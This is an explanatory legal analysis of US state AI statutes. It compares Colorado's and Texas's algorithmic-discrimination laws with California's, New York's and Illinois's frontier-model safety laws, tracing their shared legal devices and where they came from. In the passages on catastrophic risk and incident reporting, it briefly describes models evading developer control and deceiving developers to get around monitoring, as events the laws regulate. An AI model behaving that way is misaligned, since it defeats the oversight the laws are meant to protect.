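# Legal devices shared by state algorithmic discrimination laws and state frontier AI laws

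## Two kinds of state AI law

Since 2024, several US states have passed laws specifically about artificial intelligence (AI). Some address algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment that results when a company uses an AI system to help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the template for the others. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. These three laws address the possibility that such a model could contribute to mass deaths or enormous property damage.

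Whatever harm a law addresses, the legislature must decide which companies have duties, how careful they must be, who can sue them, and whether a company's following a recognized standard or fixing its mistake counts in its favor. Colorado settled these matters with legal devices, meaning standard components of a statute such as a duty, a defense or a rule about who may sue. The frontier laws use some of the same devices, alter others, and omit the rest.

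### Discrimination in decisions about people

The Colorado AI Act relied on definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decision." The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* defines algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system leads to unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics include race, sex, religion, age, disability, national origin, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status, limited English proficiency and any other classification protected by state or federal law. A consequential decision is one that has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets employment, education, financial services, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on their cost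 or terms.

The act's main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. Calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers were not high-risk unless someone used them that way. A general chatbot was also not high-risk if it had a usage policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

Suppose a software firm sells a hospital group in Denver a tool that ranks job applications. The firm trained the tool on ten years of the group's hires, and the tool gives a lower score to anyone with a gap in employment. Three hundred men and 300 women apply, and the recruiters read only the top 60 files. Because more of the women have taken time off to raise children, 45 of those files belong to men and 15 to women. So 15 percent of the men advance, compared with 5 percent of the women. The ranking is a substantial factor in who gets an interview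 because it assists the decision, can change the outcome and comes from an AI system. If existing employment law does not excuse the gap, it is algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it.

In that example, the software firm is the developer and the hospital group is the deployer. The act would have required the hospital group to tell applicants about the tool before making a decision. A rejected applicant would have received the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and a chance to appeal, normally to a person if that was technically feasible. Under two exceptions, a company did not commit algorithmic discrimination by testing its own system for bias, or by using a system solely to widen its pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

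Texas has a second statute on the consumer side, HB 149 of 2025, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It is narrower on discrimination, barring anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove that intent, so the lopsided shortlist in Denver would not by itself violate the Texas law. HB 149 also imposes no general duty of reasonable care and does not require a risk-management program. But like the discrimination laws that followed Colorado's model, it lets only the attorney general enforce it, gives companies a period to cure violations, and provides a defense for companies that follow a federal risk-management standard.

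### Catastrophic risk from frontier models

The frontier laws have a single definition of catastrophic risk among them. Apart from the way the three texts print numbers, the wording is the same in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of California's SB 53; in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended version of New York's RAISE Act; and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or the Illinois Act for short. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results:

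- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

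These conditions exclude many harms. The definition covers a model that helps an attacker make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. If the attack killed 40, it would be covered only if it also seriously injured at least 11 more people or destroyed over $1 billion of property. Bad medical advice that harms thousands of users in separate conversations is not covered, because there is no single incident and the conduct is not on the list. All three laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Property can be intangible, but New York's law and the Illinois bill do not count a fall in the value of a company's shares.

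Discrimination in hiring could almost never meet this definition, and helping to build a weapon is not a consequential decision about a consumer. But the same model can fall under both kinds of law. If the hospital group in Denver had built its ranking tool on a frontier model, a discrimination law would govern the ranking, and a frontier law would govern what the model's developer did about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

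The frontier laws impose duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and impose more on "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must notify the state of any "critical safety incident". The term includes events far less serious than a catastrophe, such as a loss of control of a model that injures one person. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can qualify even without an injury, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

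Hiring discrimination happens repeatedly, to people an investigator can find, and it leaves figures the investigator can compare, such as the 15 and 5 percent above. The employer can often correct part of the harm by reopening the applications. A disaster on the statutory scale, by contrast, may happen once or never, so the state has few past cases to learn from, and no later remedy can bring back the dead. A biased refusal of medical treatment can be irreversible too, and the incident reports cover smaller events that a developer can learn from. Still, a device that corrects harm after it occurs is generally better suited to discrimination than to disasters.

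### Which laws are in force

As of early December 2026, companies must comply with only two of the six statutes below, SB 53 and Texas's HB 149.

| Law | Main concern | Signed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Algorithmic discrimination | May 2024 | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Texas HB 149 | Intentional discrimination and certain other uses of AI | June 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
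| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | December 2025, amended March 27, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado ADMT Act (SB 26-189) | Automated decisions about people | May 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | Catastrophic risk | July 6, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027, with some duties from January 1, 2028 |

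The governor signed the Colorado AI Act in 2024, and it was to apply from February 1, 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, after long objections from business, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with the narrower Colorado ADMT Act, on automated decision-making technology. No company had to comply with the Colorado AI Act and no court applied it, so it is good evidence of how a legislature put these devices together but not of how well they would have worked.

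New York's law exists in two versions that differ a great deal. The legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. An amending bill, which the New York State Senate printed on January 8, 2026, repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. It also changed the start date from ninety days after the act became law to January 1, 2027.

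July 6, 2026 is much better supported than July 7 as the date Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported from Chicago that he signed it on July 6. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* puts the signing on a Monday, which July 6 was. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315* (2026), an entry in a legislative tracker, also gives July 6 and cites the governor's announcement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives July 7. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows little opposition to the bill, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

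The official text confirms that the duties in Illinois begin in two steps. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The duties to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and to hire an independent auditor every year begin on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that the whistleblower protections also begin in January 2027. The act sets no later date for incident reports or for the reports that accompany new models, so these duties appear to begin then too. During 2027, a large developer's report on a new model would therefore have to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require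 it to have one.

Evidence about enforcement will arrive slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53 and must publish anonymized summaries of them starting January 1, 2027. Equivalent summaries are due in New York from 2028 and in Illinois from 2029. Until then, comparisons will rely mainly on the statutory texts.

### The devices, and what counts as a good transfer

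Six devices from the discrimination laws are worth following into the frontier laws:

- The law gives one set of duties to the developer, which makes or substantially modifies an AI system, and another to the deployer, which uses it on people.
- A duty of reasonable care obliges a company to take sensible precautions against risks that it knows about or could reasonably foresee.
- A required risk-management program is a set of policies, processes and staff responsibilities that a company must maintain in order to find and reduce a given risk.
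- A safe harbor tied to NIST standards protects a company that follows guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) is the usual reference.
- Enforcement by the attorney general alone means that only the state's chief legal officer can sue over a violation, so that an injured person has no private right of action under the statute.
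- A cure period gives a company a fixed time after official notice to fix a violation and avoid an enforcement action.

A device transfers well if it appears in the text of the frontier laws, if it serves the same purpose there as in the discrimination laws, and if that purpose suits catastrophic risk. "Transfer" here does not imply copying, since two legislatures can arrive at the same device separately or take it from an older body of law. In either case, the device may fit its new setting well or badly.

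Some smaller provisions outside the list of six show that a provision can meet some of the three conditions without meeting them all. Colorado did not require a developer to disclose trade secrets, or information that would create a security risk to the developer. This protection transfers well to the three frontier laws, with sensible changes. All three let a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect its trade secrets and cybersecurity. They also permit redactions for public safety and national security, which suits the new harm, since a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could be useful to an attacker. In return, the developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

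Reporting deadlines are a harder case. Under the Colorado AI Act, a developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to inform the attorney general. The frontier laws also require developers to report problems to the state, but California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. If the frontier laws had kept Colorado's 90-day deadline, they would still have had a reporting requirement with the same purpose, but it would have been nearly useless against a model that had escaped its developer's control.

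The frontier laws have no equivalent of a rejected applicant's right to appeal, and they do not need one, because a cyberattack or a weapon involves no decision about an applicant to reconsider. The lack of a device is a defect only if its function is still needed and no other provision serves it.

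## Whether the frontier laws borrowed from the discrimination laws

The frontier laws were probably not modeled on the discrimination laws. SB 53 grew out of an earlier California bill, the safety policies that AI companies had already written, and a report the governor commissioned. New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53. The frontier laws do resemble Colorado's law in some ways, but older texts that both groups of laws drew on can explain most of the similarities.

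### What would show borrowing

The best evidence of borrowing would be unusual wording that appears in both laws and nowhere earlier, or a statement by a sponsor or committee that a provision came from the other state. A shared drafter would show only that borrowing was possible. A shared idea is even weaker evidence, since many statutes let an attorney general sue or require companies to write down their procedures.

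Shared wording does not necessarily show that one law borrowed from another. The bill that the Colorado General Assembly received in 2024 and the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) both define AI in terms of a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments." The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, had already published those phrases in its own definition of an AI system. SB 53 also mentions that systems vary in their level of autonomy, which the OECD's text includes and Colorado's omits, so California's drafters did not rely on Colorado's definition alone and may never have looked at it.

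Differences in wording can count against borrowing. In Colorado's bill, "deploy" means a company's use of an AI system, while in SB 53 it means a developer's making a model available to someone else. A drafter who started from Colorado's text would have had little reason to change the meaning of such a central verb.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, in February 2024, and Colorado's bill followed in April. Nothing in the first version of SB 1047 can therefore have come from Colorado's bill, although Connecticut's legislators were working on a similar discrimination bill that February.

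### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 was much stricter than the law that replaced it. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, says that before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and make reasonable efforts to install safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat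 offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it did not account for whether a system operated in "high-risk environments," made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

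That last complaint is close to a recommendation of the Colorado AI Act, which focuses on "high-risk" systems and which Colorado's governor had signed four months earlier. The next bill, SB 53, was the obvious opportunity for California to borrow from the discrimination laws, but Wiener did not take it. The bill still selects developers by computing power and revenue, and has no test based on the decisions a model helps to make.

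SB 53 inherited much from SB 1047, which Wiener also sponsored. He kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the written safety protocols, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. He dropped the board, the mandatory shutdown capability, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and the duty of care as an enforceable rule.

### The California Report, company practice and the EU

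After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) traces SB 53's basic approach to this report. Under that approach, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for public bodies to check their claims.

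The working group argued partly from history. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, and energy companies had internal simulations of the harm their products might do. The group reasoned that earlier disclosure or outside review could have led to better policy in both cases. SB 53 includes versions of the group's three recommendations, which were to publish developers' risk assessments, combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and protect employees who report dangers that may not break any law.

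The working group also advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. This advice probably helps explain SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information. The exclusion came late, after the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had asked that the bill match the working group's marginal-risk principle more closely. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a September 11 hearing, lists the exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

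There is evidence that SB 53 drew on the California Report, of a kind that is missing for Colorado. The legislature credited the working group with "sound principles" in its findings, and the Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 sought to implement the group's recommendations. But the working group cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since a small firm can build a dangerous model, and SB 53 still reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue.

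The revenue test seems to have come from industry. In July 2025 the committee proposed a $100 million threshold and noted that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had recently mentioned that figure in its proposal for a transparency framework. Legislators later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee also added a requirement that developers disclose their capability thresholds, the test results at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. It justified this by citing documents in which Google and OpenAI had reported how close their models were to such thresholds.

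The frontier AI framework also derives directly from company practice. The legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. In a letter that appears in the September analysis, Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalize what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. The finding and the letter are better evidence of the framework's origin than its resemblance to the risk-management program that Colorado required of companies that used AI to make decisions about people.

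The evidence of borrowing from the European Union's AI Act is weaker. Both committee analyses include the sentence that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report," but it appears in a passage about which developers the bill should cover and how the state could update that coverage. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, and it lets regulators consider other measures. The July version of SB 53 was similarly flexible because it let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The sentence therefore supports some European influence on SB 53's scope, but it is little evidence of where the law's enforcement rules or reporting duties came from.

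Neither analysis mentions Colorado, although both compare SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act at some length. The July analysis touches on discrimination legislation once, when it discusses whether there were enough qualified AI auditors and notes that the same doubt had arisen over three other California bills. Two of them, AB 1018 and SB 420, concerned automated decisions about people. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, wrote AB 1018. The same legislators were therefore considering both subjects at once, which makes some exchange of ideas likely. But the shared device was the independent audit, which SB 1047 had already included. The committee added annual audits to SB 53, to begin in 2030, and legislators removed them before passage.

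### How New York and Illinois followed California

New York's original RAISE Act also resembled SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it covered models that required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, the same thresholds as the vetoed bill. The 2026 amendment replaced much of the act's text with text from California's SB 53. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that Governor Hochul announced the changes as a way to align New York's approach with that law.

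New York's drafters worked closely from California's text, as a passage in the legislative findings shows. California's legislature declared that it aimed for greater openness, "but collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care." The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same sentence with "and" in place of "but," and both continue with the same words about care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The change slightly weakens California's point that transparency would not be enough. A bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered, separate from the one that became the Illinois Act, repeats the sentence with California's "but."

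The California and New York frontier AI laws share operative provisions as well as a definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two states require identical frontier AI frameworks. Both laws list the same ten topics in the same order, beginning with technical standards and ending with risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which would be unlikely if they had been drafted independently.

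The Illinois act even defines "affiliate" the same way California's does. That alone would prove little, because federal securities rules have long used a very similar definition. But Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), a notice from the chamber's Republicans, calls the act "modeled after similar laws in California and New York." Davis Wright Tremaine also finds the same core template in all three states.

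Illinois took provisions from both predecessors, as a comparison of the features on which California and New York differ makes clear:

| Provision | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement identifying the company and its owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
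| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The short deadline and the disclosure statement follow New York, and the whistleblower protections follow California. The audit had no model in either state's final law, but it had precedents in SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53, so it too is more likely to have come from the frontier bills than from Colorado.

### General-purpose models in the early discrimination bills

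The two kinds of law were more alike at the start than they are now. As introduced in April 2024, Colorado's bill regulated general-purpose AI models as well as systems that made consequential decisions. From January 2026, the developer of a general-purpose model would have had to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results. It would have had to give companies that built on the model enough information to understand the model's limits and meet their own duties. It would also have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the content used to train the model. Developers of free, open-source models would have been exempt from these duties if they published the model's parameters and other technical details.

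Colorado's drafters plainly took this section from the EU AI Act. With small changes, the bill used the EU's definition of a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems. It also required documentation of the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, and inputs and outputs, which the EU Act lists in the same order.

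Some items on the early Colorado bill's list also appear in California's SB 53, which requires every frontier developer to publish a new model's release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and types of output. This is the closest overlap between the two, and it could in principle reflect borrowing. But model cards, the short technical descriptions that companies already publish with new models, ordinarily contain this information, and SB 53 accepts a model card that includes it. Colorado's list was also mainly for the developer's own records and the attorney general's investigations, whereas California's is for the public.

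The laws also had different purposes. The EU AI Act sets basic documentation duties for general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose systemic risk, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Colorado's bill adapted the basic duties but omitted the further ones, which are much closer to what SB 53 requires. The EU law would therefore have been more useful than Colorado's bill to a California drafter working on catastrophic risk.

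Colorado then removed most of this material, so the enacted law that other states could copy lacked the part most relevant to frontier developers. An early rewrite, the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), still counted the maker of a general-purpose model as a developer, but no longer counted someone as a developer just for making a generative system. The enacted version omitted the documentation duties for general-purpose models, the copyright policy and training summary, and the duties to mark and disclose synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. It kept a requirement to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious.

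Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024, which passed the state Senate but never received a House vote, had similar provisions on general-purpose models. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, led a multistate group of legislators who discussed AI policy and compared bills. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's bill, took part. The group is a good explanation for the similarity between the Colorado and Connecticut bills. It may also have given legislators interested in frontier models a chance to learn about the same devices, but that alone is not evidence that they did.

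### Privacy law as a common source

State privacy laws are the most likely source of the enforcement clauses in the discrimination bills. Colorado's bill, as introduced, let only the attorney general and district attorneys enforce it, barred private suits, and, for a limited time, gave companies 60 days to cure violations. The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 combined the same provisions. The AI bill also referred to that act's right to opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Rodriguez had also sponsored the privacy act, and Maroney had sponsored Connecticut's.

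California had its own privacy and consumer protection statutes, so Wiener did not need Colorado as a model for enforcement by the attorney general. Trade associations could still have proposed a device from one state's law in another state. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a cure right of at least 60 days in SB 53, and Colorado's bill as introduced had a 60-day cure right. But their arguments, as reproduced in the September analysis, do not cite Colorado, and California enacted SB 53 without a cure right.

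Direct borrowing from Colorado therefore remains unproven for all six devices. The California analyses do not mention it, which is fairly strong evidence against borrowing in the provisions they trace to other sources, such as incident reporting and the frontier AI framework. The omission is weaker evidence for routine clauses on penalties and enforcement, because a committee would seldom explain where those came from. Wiener's correspondence or drafting files could still show that those clauses came from Colorado. If so, legislators in New York and Illinois, who worked from California's text, might have borrowed from Colorado without knowing it.

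## The split between developers and deployers

The Colorado AI Act divided its duties between developers and deployers, while the frontier laws impose duties only on developers. Covering only developers makes good sense when the danger comes from the weapons information a model can provide, but less sense when it depends on what a customer lets the model do.

### Two roles in the Colorado AI Act

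The definitions that the Colorado General Assembly adopted in 2024 limited both developers and deployers to those doing business in the state. A company that built a high-risk tool and used it on its own applicants was both a developer and a deployer.

The division reflects what each company can know. The software firm in the Denver example knows what data it trained its ranking tool on and how it tested the tool, but it may never see the applicants. The hospital group sees the applicants and the results but cannot easily inspect the tool. The act would therefore have required the firm to give the hospital group documents covering:

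- the tool's purpose, intended benefits and reasonably foreseeable uses, and any uses the firm knew to be harmful or inappropriate
- the types of data the firm trained it on, and how the firm checked that data for suitability and bias
- its known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination, and what the firm had done to reduce those risks
- how the firm tested it before supplying it
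- its intended outputs, and how a person should use and monitor it when it affects a consequential decision
- anything else the hospital group needed in order to meet its own duties or understand the outputs

The firm also had to give the hospital group, as far as feasible, material such as model cards so that the group could complete an impact assessment. This was a yearly written review of the tool's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. The firm had to give the same documents to any other developer of the system, so the information could pass along a chain of companies.

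Some information would also have passed from deployers to developers. If the hospital group noticed that 15 percent of men and 5 percent of women were advancing and sent the firm a credible report of discrimination, the firm would have had 90 days to report it to the attorney general and warn every other customer it knew of. The warning could have protected applicants to other employers.

The hospital group owed its own duties mainly to the applicants. Before the decision, it had to give them a plain-language description of the tool, the nature of the decision and a way to contact the group. It also had to tell them if Colorado's privacy law gave them a right to opt out of profiling. If it rejected an applicant, it had to give reasons, including how and how much the tool had contributed, what type of data the tool had processed and where the data came from. It had to provide all this in every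 language in which it normally sent consumers contracts and similar information. An employer that had bought its tool could hardly have provided this information without the developer's documents. As a deployer, the group would also have needed a risk-management program.

An exemption for small deployers relied even more on the developer. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the program, the impact assessment and a public statement about its systems if it used a system only in ways the developer had disclosed and gave consumers the developer's impact assessment. It lost the exemption if it trained the system on its own data, because the developer's assessment might then no longer describe the system.

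A deployer could also become a developer by making an "intentional and substantial modification," which the act defined as a deliberate change that creates any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Suppose the hospital group's programmers adjusted the tool to mark down applicants who lived more than 20 miles away. If distance from the hospital is closely related to race in Denver, that change would have made the group a developer. The group would not have had to write the developer's documents while it used the altered tool only on its own applicants, but it would have owed the full set to an unrelated clinic if it supplied the tool to one.

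A change that resulted from a tool's continued learning after delivery did not count as a modification if the deployer had planned for it in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation included it. Without that exception, an employer could have become a developer just by continuing to use a self-updating tool.

### How the Colorado ADMT Act divides fault

*Senate Bill 26-189*, the Colorado ADMT Act, keeps the developer and deployer roles but requires less of each. From January 2027, a developer must describe its system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data, known limitations and proper use. It must also tell deployers about material updates. It no longer has to explain how it tested for discrimination, and it must disclose only the limitations and risks it knows about, not those it could have foreseen.

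The new act also changes the test for modification. Anyone who deliberately changes a system becomes a developer if the change materially alters the system's intended, advertised or contracted use. The hospital group would probably not become a developer by marking down distant applicants, because the tool would still rank applicants. It would become one by converting a shift-scheduling tool into one that ranks applicants, and the original maker would no longer count as the developer. This test is easier to apply than one based on foreseeable discrimination, but it does not cover a change that makes a hiring tool more biased without altering its purpose.

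The main addition is a set of rules on fault. If a person sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over a decision that the technology materially influenced, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. Suppose some of the rejected women in Denver sue, and the court sets damages at $1 million. It finds the software firm 70 percent at fault, for a score that penalized gaps in employment, and the hospital group 30 percent, for reading only the top 60 files without checking the effect. The firm's share is $700,000 and the hospital group's is $300,000. The act does not change existing law on whether the women could collect the full sum from either company.

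The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, and the system materially influenced the decision. If the firm had sold its tool only for scheduling, and the hospital group had used it to rank applicants anyway, the firm would owe nothing under these rules. Even when the use was intended, a court must still find unlawful discrimination and assign the developer a share of the fault. *SB 189*, Tatiana Rice's comparison of the two Colorado acts for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, summarizes the rule slightly too broadly when it says that developers are liable when their systems function as designed.

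Any contract clause that passes a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discrimination to the other is void, although both may buy insurance. The one exception is that a developer that supplied the required documents can still enforce a clause making the deployer cover the cost of uses the developer never intended. Developers therefore have a financial reason to state their intended uses clearly and narrowly.

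The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the new act as "far from gutting" the earlier protections, partly because of its liability provisions. This view has some merit, since a rejected applicant can ask the employer for the system's name, version and developer, which a lawyer would need to add the developer to a discrimination suit. But the suit comes after the harm, and the new act drops the impact assessments that might have revealed the problem earlier.

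### One role, sorted by computing power and revenue

California, New York and Illinois define the regulated company by what it trains. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the threshold of 10^26 operations applies as soon as training begins. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 2 × 10^25 for later training would be covered, because its total would be 1.1 × 10^26.

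The $500 million revenue test uses the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as large, but an independent start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and sold almost nothing does not, however capable its model is. New York's original act would have counted that start-up as large if it had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold.

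Developers can plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can predict whether they will cross thresholds like these. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. By contrast, whether a system was high-risk under the Colorado AI Act depended on which decisions it influenced, and a customer might determine that long after the developer had finished its work.

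The frontier laws, unlike Colorado's law, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, and the Illinois General Assembly added research to that exception. So a developer can let outside experts test a model before release without having to publish the report required at deployment.

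A company that only uses someone else's model has no duties under these definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes this about New York's amended act, including for companies that license or host a model or build applications on it. The same follows in California and Illinois, which also define developers by whether they train a model.

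New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement only from large frontier developers, but a penalty clause in each act is worded more broadly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current statement, and Illinois copied the clause. Read alone, it could seem to cover a cloud company that runs another developer's model. The wording is probably loose drafting rather than a separate duty for operators, given who must make the statement and that neither act defines a large frontier model.

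The original RAISE Act (AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025) also treated a buyer that acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model as the large developer, with all of that developer's responsibilities. The amended act has no such rule. On a plain reading of its text, a company that had never trained a frontier model could buy one from a failing developer and offer it to the public without being a frontier developer.

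### When the developer is the only user

An AI company may use a new model internally for months, for example to write software or conduct research, before selling it. During that time, nobody outside the company is deploying the model in either sense of the word, but it could still evade control or help an employee do something dangerous.

Colorado's split between developers and deployers did not capture this well. The act covered a developer that used its own hiring tool on its own applicants, because that developer was also a deployer. But a system was high-risk only if it influenced a consequential decision about a person, and writing software is not such a decision. The act also did not restrict research, testing and development before a system reached the market, unless the testing took place under real-world conditions.

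The frontier laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its development, storage and deployment. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) from theft, and manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state.

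New York's original act dealt with internal use more directly, defining "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A large developer that wanted its engineers to use a new model for ordinary work would first have needed a written safety protocol and safeguards against unreasonable risk. The amended act, like SB 53, leaves those precautions to the developer's framework and does not require a public report on a model until the developer releases it. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs no framework, so it does not have to describe how it controls a model it uses only internally.

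### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose now that the Denver software firm did not build its ranking tool from scratch. It rents access to a frontier model from a large frontier developer, here called the AI company, and adapts the model to score applications. The hospital group buys the finished tool, and the AI company also offers the model in California, New York and Illinois. When the tool gives women with gaps in employment lower scores, the laws assign these duties:

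| Law | Hospital group | Software firm | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (never took effect) | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal for applicants; report to the attorney general | Documents for the hospital group; warning to the attorney general and other customers | Unclear |
| Colorado ADMT Act | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of a rejection; human review on request where commercially reasonable; its share of fault | Documents and notice of updates; its share of fault if the group used the tool as intended | Probably nothing, unless it offered the model for such tools |
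| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing about discrimination |

Colorado exempts hospitals from much of the ADMT Act, but not when they make employment decisions, so the hospital group's medical work does not exempt it from these duties.

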